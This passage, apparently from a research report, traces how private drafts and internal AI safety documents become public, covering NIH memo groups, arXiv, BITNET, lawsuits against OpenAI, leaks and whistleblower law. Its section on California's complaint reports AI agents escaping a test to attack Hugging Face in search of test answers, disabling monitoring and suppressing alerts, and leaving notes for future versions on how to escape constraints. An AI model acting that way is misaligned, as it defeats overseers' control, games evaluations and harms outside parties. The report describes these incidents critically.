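The groups were already straining the NIH's budget. Every member received every memo, so a group that doubled both its members and its memos needed four times as much paper and postage. The genetic code group circulated about 15 memos a week to 1,472 members. That came to some 22,000 copies at 41 cents each, or about $9,000 a week. The whole program was on course to cost more than $400,000 a year, and the NIH sometimes took two months to mail a memo. Members of the genetic code group read no more than the title or summary of about two-thirds of the memos they received.

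In January 1966 Albritton asked 39 members who edited leading journals whether the exchange was a threat. Most said no, including the editor of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry*, who was passing on the view of an international commission of biochemical editors. But in April the American Association of Immunologists, which published its own journal, voted 56 to 39 to stop publishing papers that the immunology group had circulated. Its members complained that the memos weren't refereed and might eventually replace journals. They also thought it improper for a government agency to send papers only to a selected group. *Nature* and *Science* also attacked the program.

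In September the same biochemical editors met in Vienna and agreed to refuse any paper that had circulated in the groups. Biologists needed journal publications for their careers, so few would have kept sending in preprints. Two months later the NIH announced that it would close the program. It said that the experiment had shown the idea could work, and that the groups had outgrown the agency's facilities.

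Green thought the editors really feared losing prestige, because the groups delivered the same papers 6 to 12 months before the journals did. But he had cofounded the program and was bitter about its end, and members of the genetic code group most often estimated the lead at only one to three months. Still, the program's growth explains the editors' sudden change of mind better than any new flaw in the memos does. Rising costs might have forced the NIH to shrink the program, but the ban would have emptied the largest groups anyway. The interferon group, with 250 members, voted to continue under another sponsor. It limited memos to eight pages and lasted until at least the late 1970s.

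### From photocopies to a server

Journal editors were just as hostile to a similar exchange proposed for physics, which ran for only a trial year, mostly as a list of new preprints. High-energy physicists kept mailing one another photocopies. Ginsparg (2011), in *It was twenty years ago today*, recalls that authors sent them to only a few people, for practical reasons. Physicists lower in the hierarchy depended on the generosity of those on the "A-list", and aspiring researchers at less prestigious institutions often received nothing.

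Email helped a little. Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher in Princeton, collected preprints by hand and forwarded them to more than a hundred people, mostly junior. In June 1991 a physicist said he was worried that emailed papers would fill his disk allowance while he was traveling. His remark gave Paul Ginsparg the idea of storing every paper on one central computer, which would send the full text only to people who asked for it. Adding a reader to Ginsparg's server cost almost nothing, unlike in the NIH scheme, where each new member had made every memo more expensive.

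Ginsparg wrote the software in a couple of afternoons, and the first paper arrived on August 14, 1991. He expected about 100 papers a year and planned to delete each after three months. Physicists sent 400 in the first six months, and he never deleted any. The server became arXiv. Ginsparg wrote in *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) that he had meant to remove some of the "inadvertent unfairness" of a system in which early access depended on geography and institutional rank.

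Physicists in poorer countries told him that they finally felt in the loop, because they heard about new ideas in time and other people read their papers. Their messages are good evidence that access had been a problem, but they don't show how much the server changed who made discoveries. The server also opened up only finished manuscripts. Physicists' comments on each other's early drafts stayed private, as did the email exchanges that often turned into first drafts.

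### What BITNET changed

BITNET was an early network that let universities exchange email and files. Three institutions had connected by the end of 1981, and 225 had by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used these different joining dates to estimate how the network affected collaboration. They studied the 270 American universities that published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991, and recorded whether each of the 36,315 possible pairs had published together in a given year. They then compared how collaboration changed in pairs where both had joined BITNET with how it changed in the other pairs.

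Once both universities had joined, their chance of publishing together rose by about 40%. Joint papers were rare, so this meant roughly seven more collaborating pairs a year for every 10,000 connected pairs. The increase was largest, at 133%, between universities in the top third for research funding and those in the middle third. Universities in the middle third also published more in these journals after joining, while those in the top and bottom thirds did not.

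For the top and middle pairs, the effect was several times larger when the two universities were less than 100 kilometers apart. Email seems to have been most useful to people who could also meet. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many involved researchers who had once worked at the same institution, usually as professor and student.

Universities chose when to join BITNET, and some may have joined because their engineers were about to collaborate more anyway. Agrawal and Goldfarb found no rise in collaboration before the connection, which counts against this but doesn't rule it out. Because the seven journals published a fairly stable number of papers, the study can show who took part in research but not whether engineers as a whole produced more of it. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) comes closer to measuring output, finding that inventors with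 university ties patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in new teams. Both studies concern a tool for contacting people, and an engineer with an email address could still be left off a colleague's list.

### What carries over to alignment research

Access to drafts in alignment research depends on personal contacts, much as it did in physics before 1991. If the BITNET results apply here too, better online access would help a researcher at a lesser-known London university more than one in Bangalore, because the London researcher can follow up comments in person.

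Missing a draft is probably worse in alignment research than it was in biology. A biologist outside the exchange groups could read most of the same papers in a journal within a year or so, whereas MIRI took four and a half years to publish Yudkowsky's requirements for an AGI project, and Amodei's memo on computing power remains unpublished. But journal editors could not stop alignment researchers from circulating drafts, as they did with biologists, because many alignment researchers don't need journals.

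The older cases are least useful for explaining why people keep drafts private. Physicists in 1991 generally wanted others to read their papers but lacked a cheap way to send them, so they used Ginsparg's server as soon as it existed. Alignment researchers can already post drafts publicly for free. Many still keep them private because they fear looking foolish or want franker comments, and a better server would not change those reasons.

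Ginsparg's story has no close parallel to information hazards or company secrecy. His first users worked in a small area of theoretical physics, where a paper was unlikely to help anyone build something dangerous or reveal an employer's next product. Leo Szilard's decision to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret is a closer precedent for withholding a hazardous draft. Even the editors who met in Vienna wanted the public to read the papers eventually, in their journals, while an AI company may prefer that outsiders never see a draft.

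## What have lawsuits revealed about AI companies' internal safety documents?

AI companies can usually keep internal safety documents private unless someone sues. Lawsuits against OpenAI have produced sworn testimony that its chief executive, Sam Altman, misled a colleague about a safety review, and an admission that the company lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. News coverage of these cases contains much less about the safety research, partly because the lawyers were looking for other information.

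### How a lawsuit makes a document public

During discovery in a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents relevant to the case, and the other side must search its email, chats and files and hand over what it finds. A company can withhold some material, especially confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, which are privileged. Before the trial, lawyers can also question witnesses under oath in depositions. A witness who knowingly lies about something important commits perjury.

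Documents that a company hands over in discovery don't automatically become public. The judge usually issues a protective order that forbids the side receiving confidential documents from passing them on. Outsiders see a document only if a lawyer attaches it to a court filing or uses it as a trial exhibit. Even then, the filing may be under seal, with the sensitive passages blacked out, until a judge orders its release or the company stops objecting.

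*OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) describes a court memorandum unsealed that September in news publishers' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The memorandum quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who had written internally that AI products threatened publishers' existence. The publishers argue that OpenAI knew its products would compete with their journalism, so their lawyers had good reason to quote him but no reason to add any message in which he was more hopeful.

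The exhibits in a lawsuit are not a fair sample of a company's messages, because lawyers choose them to help their side. Suppose two companies each hand over 10,000 messages about safety, and 200 describe a serious lapse at one company but 5,000 do at the other. If the opposing lawyers choose the worst 50 in each case, all of those exhibits will describe a serious lapse, although one company has 25 times as many such messages as the other. The defending lawyers' exhibits don't correct this, because they choose messages that flatter their client or embarrass the plaintiff.

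### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk cofounded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). He accused Sam Altman and others of turning a charity into a business without telling him. The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman*.

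Three weeks later, on May 18, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that Musk had three years to sue and that the jurors found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

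The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit for suing. Nobody in the case therefore ruled on whether the testimony about safety was true. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this might be difficult, DW reports, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact.

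She had also warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a debate over AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*, but the subject kept coming up. In the exchanges that reporters described, lawyers often raised it to make a witness look unreliable or hypocritical. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, wanted to show that Musk was not the defender of safety he claimed to be. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) recounts that Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said Musk's meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

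Musk was also questioned about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. He admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" are, although his own AI company, xAI, issues them. This testimony reveals hardly anything about what the safety team was working on.

Savitt also asked Musk about emails he had written before OpenAI's founding, but the ones in PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* concern what kind of corporation it should be. Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This has some bearing on safety, because the founders were arguing about who would control a technology they thought could be dangerous, but it doesn't show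 how they planned to make that technology safe. OpenAI has published other early emails, such as Ilya Sutskever's 2017 forecast of hardware costs, but it chose ones it was happy to make public.

Reporters and readers then chose which of the hundreds of exhibits to focus on. The most famous was a text exchange from November 2023, when the board had briefly removed Altman, about whether he would get his job back. He asked Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied that they were very bad. The exchange inspired many memes (Fortune, 2026).

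### Murati's testimony about the safety board

Murati also gave the most specific evidence about a safety procedure, in a video deposition that the court heard on May 6. According to The Verge, as cited in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. She said his statement was incorrect, and answered no when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. She added that by the fall of 2023 he was "not always" candid with her, that he undermined her, and that he set executives against one another.

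Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that removed Altman, described what seems to be the same incident in her own deposition. According to a news report that Sarkari Forms reposted, she identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. She said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department said the safety board didn't need to review it before its launch in India.

Murati's and McCauley's accounts are more convincing together if each learned of the incident separately, but McCauley may have been repeating what Murati told the board. Murati was among the employees who had complained about Altman's management before the board removed him, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

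The news reports don't fully agree either. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists a deployment of GPT-4 in India, not GPT-4 Turbo, among the red flags that led to Altman's removal. Someone may have conflated two incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Murati recalled Musk creating chaos among top executives. "Musk" is probably a mistake for "Altman", since her other reported complaints were all about Altman and Musk had left the board in 2018. The transcript is a better source for the exact words.

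Even a perfect transcript would not settle whether the lawyers cleared the model. The best evidence would be whatever they wrote to Altman at the time, which OpenAI could probably withhold as privileged. Reports of Murati's testimony also leave unclear whether the safety board eventually reviewed the model.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo had not yet proved the incident when he asked an expert witness, Schizer, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, Piedmont Exedra reports. He was answering a hypothetical question about how nonprofit boards should behave and had no evidence of his own about what Altman did.

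The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the suit as sour grapes from a competitor who wanted to slow it down and help xAI. Musk's motives don't affect whether Murati was right. Readers might reasonably consider hers, because she now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, but she testified under oath. Her testimony is fairly strong evidence that Altman told her the lawyers had cleared the model and that she later stopped believing him. It is weaker evidence that he knew the statement was false, since he could have misunderstood what a lawyer told him.

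Some testimony helped OpenAI. A witness named Campbell said xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, according to the report that Sarkari Forms reposted.

### California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when its AI agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, according to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to find the answers to the test.

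California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. Bonta makes the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* "based on information and belief", which means the state has reason to think they are true and hopes to prove them, but doesn't claim to know them firsthand. Some of the allegations have much better support than others.

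| Bonta's claim | Support for it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's own announcement in July and technical report in August |
| OpenAI missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks | The same technical report |
| Agents working inside OpenAI suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring | OpenAI's own report in October |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office, as the office relays it |
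| AI progress may soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control | A quoted statement by current and former OpenAI employees |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Allegation |
| The attack resulted from a culture that put growth before safety | Allegation |

OpenAI had already publicly admitted most of what the complaint can document. It acknowledged in its August report that it had failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Bonta goes further, alleging that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight anyway, but the introduction to his complaint quotes no internal memo or message to support this.

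The main thing outsiders learned from the investigation is the figure of 80 incidents. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The company may have hidden the others or thought them too minor to announce. Outsiders can't tell which without a description of each incident, and Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

Before suing, California Attorney General Bonta tried to get documents from OpenAI through an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for records that doesn't require a lawsuit. He served it on September 30. By his account, OpenAI sent back only blog posts, other material that was already public, and a few dozen messages to outsiders with passages blacked out. If that is accurate, California sued without having seen much of what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another about safety.

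Alabama announced its own subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Fifteen states also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. They were alarmed that the agent had reportedly left notes telling future versions of itself how to escape the company's constraints. They learned this from Reuters, not from OpenAI's files. The demand can keep OpenAI from deleting the records, but it doesn't give anyone access to them.

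OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the Hugging Face hack, and to stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which Bonta disputes.

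Those reports are more informative than anything in the complaint's introduction, but OpenAI set their scope. It published its own 37-page account and asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, which ran to 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Warnings from earlier weeks would have fallen outside that period.

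Discovery could eventually reveal more, but probably not soon. Musk's case took 25 months from the first filing to trial. At the same pace, California's case would reach trial in December 2028, when the models involved will be long out of date. The two sides could also settle before then, and most of the documents might never become public.

### Suits over harm to ChatGPT users

Lawyers for people who say ChatGPT harmed them have made more direct claims about safety testing. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California, including claims of wrongful death. According to their press release, summarized in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic (too eager to agree with users and flatter them).

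Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. In the complaint, he makes that allegation on information and belief, and claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. By mid-November, Boone reports, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to users. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

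The press release alleges that warnings about GPT-4o existed, but without the text of those warnings, readers can't tell who wrote them, how serious the writer thought the problem was, or whether anyone ran more tests afterwards. A safety team that does its job will object to something before almost every release, so readers can learn little from the existence of a warning until they can compare it with the warnings about models that turned out well.

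These suits could still expose more safety records than Musk's did. Musk's lawyers needed to show that OpenAI had betrayed its mission as a charity, and the judge kept steering them away from AI's dangers. If a family claims that OpenAI knew a model was harmful and released it anyway, test results and the arguments over them are central to the case. Each side's lawyers would look for the results that best supported their case, so the jury might see both the worst and the most reassuring.

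### What a historian can learn from court records

An exhibit has a great advantage over most evidence about private discussion because it fixes a document's wording and usually its date and recipients. Readers don't have to rely on an author's memory, as they do with Dario Amodei's memo on computing power, or worry that somebody has edited the file since. A single authentic message can also disprove a general claim, such as a company's insistence that nobody raised concerns about a model.

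Court testimony has a weakness in this respect, because witnesses risk punishment for lying but not for misremembering. Murati was answering questions about events of 2023 in a case that reached trial in 2026. Opposing lawyers can test a witness's memory, but they do so only where it helps their client. According to Piedmont Exedra, Savitt did this when he suggested that Musk's account at trial differed from his earlier sworn testimony.

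Historians can't use exhibits to work out how common a problem was. The figure of 80 losses of control is better evidence than 80 hand-picked emails would be, since OpenAI apparently gave it as a total, but historians would still need to know how many comparable tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses would be 8% of 1,000 tests, or 0.008% of a million. Historians would also need to know whether OpenAI counted a brief, harmless escape the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

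Comparing companies is even riskier. OpenAI looks worse in court records than its competitors partly because people have sued it more over these matters. A careless company that nobody has sued would have no embarrassing exhibits. It is just as risky to conclude from the lack of an exhibit that a debate never happened. OpenAI's researchers may have argued for months about whether a training method was safe, but Musk's lawyers had little use for evidence of that debate unless it made Altman look dishonest.

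Court cases may also leave future historians with fewer documents. OpenAI's staff have seen private texts parodied in songs, and some will probably raise their next objection in person or by phone, which leaves no written record.

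## What have leaks and departing staff revealed about safety inside AI companies?

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman that drew on two sets of private documents about OpenAI. The first was about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, compiled for its board in 2023. The second was more than 200 pages of material tied to the private notes of Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he cofounded Anthropic. Copies of the Amodei material had already circulated in Silicon Valley, but the public had not seen them.

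Unlike the lawyers in Musk's lawsuit, the reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, didn't have to argue for a client. They interviewed more than 100 people and, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking. Readers still depend on what the two chose to quote. Their article is 16,000 words long, according to *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). At 300 words a page, the two sets of documents would contain about 81,000 words, so even an article of that length made up entirely of quotations would include less than a fifth of them.

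### How Sutskever's memo got out

Sutskever testified about the origin of his memo in October 2025 as part of Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been discussing Altman with OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever got most or all of the screenshots from Mira Murati.

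Sutskever sent the memo only to those three directors. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak, but a copy survived, and Musk's lawyers made it Exhibit 19.

One of them read the document's opening charge, that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", into the record six months before the New Yorker article appeared. The article quotes the same charge, which is good evidence that the magazine had the real document.

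The memo described in the transcript is 52 pages long, while Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that the magazine had seventy pages of material. The magazine probably also counted a similar memo that Sutskever sent the board criticizing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which would then be about 18 pages long. Musk's lawyers didn't have the Brockman memo. At the end of the deposition they complained that Sutskever's side had withheld it, and Sutskever's lawyer answered that they had known about it for some time and never asked for it. A leak can therefore reveal documents that discovery misses because nobody requested them.

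### The GPT-4 Turbo review

The most specific safety allegation in Sutskever's memo concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which also came up in Murati's and McCauley's testimony. He titled one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, then a senior OpenAI executive, and the company's deployment safety board.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about this section. All its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever answered that he had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

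His answers make it more likely that McCauley was repeating Murati's account, because McCauley was one of the three people who received the memo. Three people have described what happened, but perhaps only Murati could do so first-hand. The screenshots may be better evidence than anyone's memory if they show what Altman and Kwon wrote at the time.

Other claims in the memo had reached Sutskever through even more people. He wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He had heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Altman maintains that Y Combinator didn't fire him, Tech Brew reports. In the memo, Sutskever suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he didn't know whether they had done so. When Eddy asked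 why he hadn't talked to those people himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

### Many incidents and few witnesses

Farrow and Marantz describe "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", some of them trivial, in a passage quoted by Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They found no single damning episode. Fortune reports that Toner gave the court a similar explanation for the board's decision to remove Altman, citing a pattern of behavior rather than one cause.

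The strength of such an argument depends on whether the incidents come from separate witnesses. If ten incidents are independent and each has an even chance of an innocent explanation, the chance that all ten are innocent is 1 in 1,024. But if one person reported them all, and there is a 10% chance that this person misread Altman throughout, the chance that all are innocent is at least 10%, however many incidents that person reports.

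The New Yorker's hundred interviews partly address this problem, because they included people who had worked with Altman at different times and companies. But people in a small industry repeat what they hear from each other. Farrow told WNYC that investors, officials and rivals had passed on damaging rumors about Altman's private life, often presenting them as common knowledge. After months of checking, the reporters found no evidence for the most persistent of them. They had also received dossiers from intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of whom he paid. In Farrow's view, such claims distracted from the better-supported criticism.

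People who agree on what Altman did may still disagree about why. Sue Yoon, a former board member, told the reporters that he was no "Machiavellian villain" but could convince himself of his own changing sales pitches, according to Mother Jones (2026). If Yoon is right, Altman may have believed some of the false statements that Sutskever's memo attributes to him when he made them. Either way, a safety board would lack the accurate information it needs.

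### Promises that staff could check

Some allegations are about commitments, which are easier to check than claims about character. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its new superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Techzine reports that four employees told the New Yorker the team got 1 to 2%. Tech Brew adds that this was on the oldest hardware.

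The gap between OpenAI's promise and what employees described may be smaller than it looks. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. An even split would give the team 5% of that total in the first year. If OpenAI's computing power then tripled, the team's share of the new total would be under 2%, which is about what the employees described. But OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after the promise, so the team could not have received the rest. Internal records of how much computing power each team used would show how large the gap was, but no leak has included them.

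Amodei's notes concern an older promise, a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with another project that was closer to building AGI safely, and would help it instead. According to Tech Brew, preserving this clause was Amodei's top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, but as the deal was closing he discovered that Microsoft had received the power to veto any merger with such a project. This is one of the more useful claims in the notes because a single contract could confirm or refute it. It also shows how a company can leave the wording of a public commitment intact while giving up its effect in a document that outsiders never see.

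In a third case, critics inside OpenAI alleged that its leaders had once considered selling AGI to the highest bidder among governments, playing the United States, China and Russia off against each other. Some staff threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that this was only one of many ideas, and it never carried out the plan. This case is harder to judge. Executives could defend a brainstorming session the way researchers defend private drafts, on the ground that people need somewhere to be wrong, but the threats to resign suggest that some of those who heard the idea took it seriously.

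### OpenAI's answers

Altman admitted to the magazine that his outlook didn't match much of traditional AI safety, but said OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Tech Brew reported that when the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed not to recognize the category.

Altman responded again days after the New Yorker article was published, in a blog post written after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as saying he was not proud of being averse to conflict, which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", or of how he had handled the dispute with the old board. In these remarks he apologizes for his conduct as a manager but doesn't answer the claims about the safety review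 or the computing power.

OpenAI gave a more direct answer in March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing Altman's removal. The company announced that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or security. This is compatible with Sutskever's memo, since directors can lose trust in someone who misinforms colleagues about a safety review without thinking that the product is dangerous. Outsiders can't establish more than that because WilmerHale released no written report. Six people involved in the inquiry thought it seemed designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine.

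### Why people left

Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and explained why on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He gave no figures, but his account is stronger evidence than the percentages that unnamed employees recalled two years later, because he wrote it under his own name while the events were fresh and was describing resources he had managed himself.

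A resignation is much weaker evidence of safety problems when the person doesn't explain it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* begins the 2024 wave of safety departures with Sutskever, followed by Leike and a handful of others. But Sutskever testified under oath that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He may have been tactful, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Even so, his resignation shouldn't count as a protest unless he says it was one.

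Anthropic's founding also had more than one cause. Fortune (2024) gives the usual account that a group of employees left OpenAI over safety concerns. Sutskever's memo also describes a power struggle, in which Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, though he told the lawyers that he didn't know exactly what they were, only that he thought they were unfair. Amodei might have wanted more control because he was worried about safety, so both accounts can be true.

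Some departing staff give reasons too general to check. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he described no particular decision, so the letter revealed very little about Anthropic's safeguards.

### The price of speaking

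Until May 2024, OpenAI's former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. The company asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticize it or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, refused to sign when he left in April 2024, though he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its net worth.

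In May 2024, Vox exposed terms in OpenAI's exit papers that threatened former employees' vested equity. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with similar provisions that Altman had signed. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers and told former employees that it would not enforce them.

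The episode makes former employees' earlier silence hard to interpret. If people must give up most of their savings to criticize a company, those who speak will mostly be the angriest or the least dependent on the money, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from the others' silence. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking the companies to abandon agreements that penalize criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They described why they found it hard to speak, but revealed few new facts about the risks.

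### A draft that cost its author a job

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team and another of Carlsmith's reviewers. The Information reported at the time that the company accused him of leaking. Two months later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI, removed what he considered sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

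Aschenbrenner believed the real reason for his dismissal was an earlier memo in which he had warned that OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies were inadequate. He had shared it with board members and received a formal warning. OpenAI denied that raising security concerns had led to his dismissal, and said it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

OpenAI has published neither the document nor its reasons for dismissing him, so outsiders can't tell which version is right. By Aschenbrenner's account, he did what alignment researchers at nonprofits do routinely. A nonprofit researcher can have twenty people comment on a Google Doc without anyone calling it a leak, but an AI company can treat the same act as a breach of confidence, and the author may not find out until after sharing the draft. Other employees probably responded by keeping their drafts inside the company, where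 their colleagues share most of the same assumptions.

### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long collection called *The OpenAI Files*. The groups compiled it from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and the media had already covered much of this material, according to Nolan (2025) in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Despite its name, the collection was not a leak. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

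A compilation like this helps readers find things, but it can make a few sources look like many. Karen Hao reported in the Atlantic Sutskever's remark that Altman should not have his finger on the button for AGI. Nolan repeats it in her report on the *Files*, and the New Yorker quoted much the same words in 2026. A reader who sees all three has still learned only one thing about what Sutskever thought. To check how many sources there are, a reader can trace each claim back to the person who saw or wrote the original, and count those people.

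### What the law protects

Laws written for AI whistleblowers would do little to protect most of the disclosures above. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have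 done about the report.

The Act does not protect an employee who goes to a magazine or sends a draft to three researchers elsewhere. It might cover an employee who reports a skipped safety review, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The employee could then report the breach without showing that the model was dangerous.

The European Union protects a wider range of people and ways of reporting. Its Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the disclosure has to concern a breach of the law, and many safety complaints are about legal conduct, such as giving a research team less computing power than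 it expected.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law to the government or within the company, and employers could not use contracts to waive those protections. It would address agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused more directly than it would help someone in Aschenbrenner's position, because it does not cover reports to outside researchers.

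### Grievances, rivals and missing records

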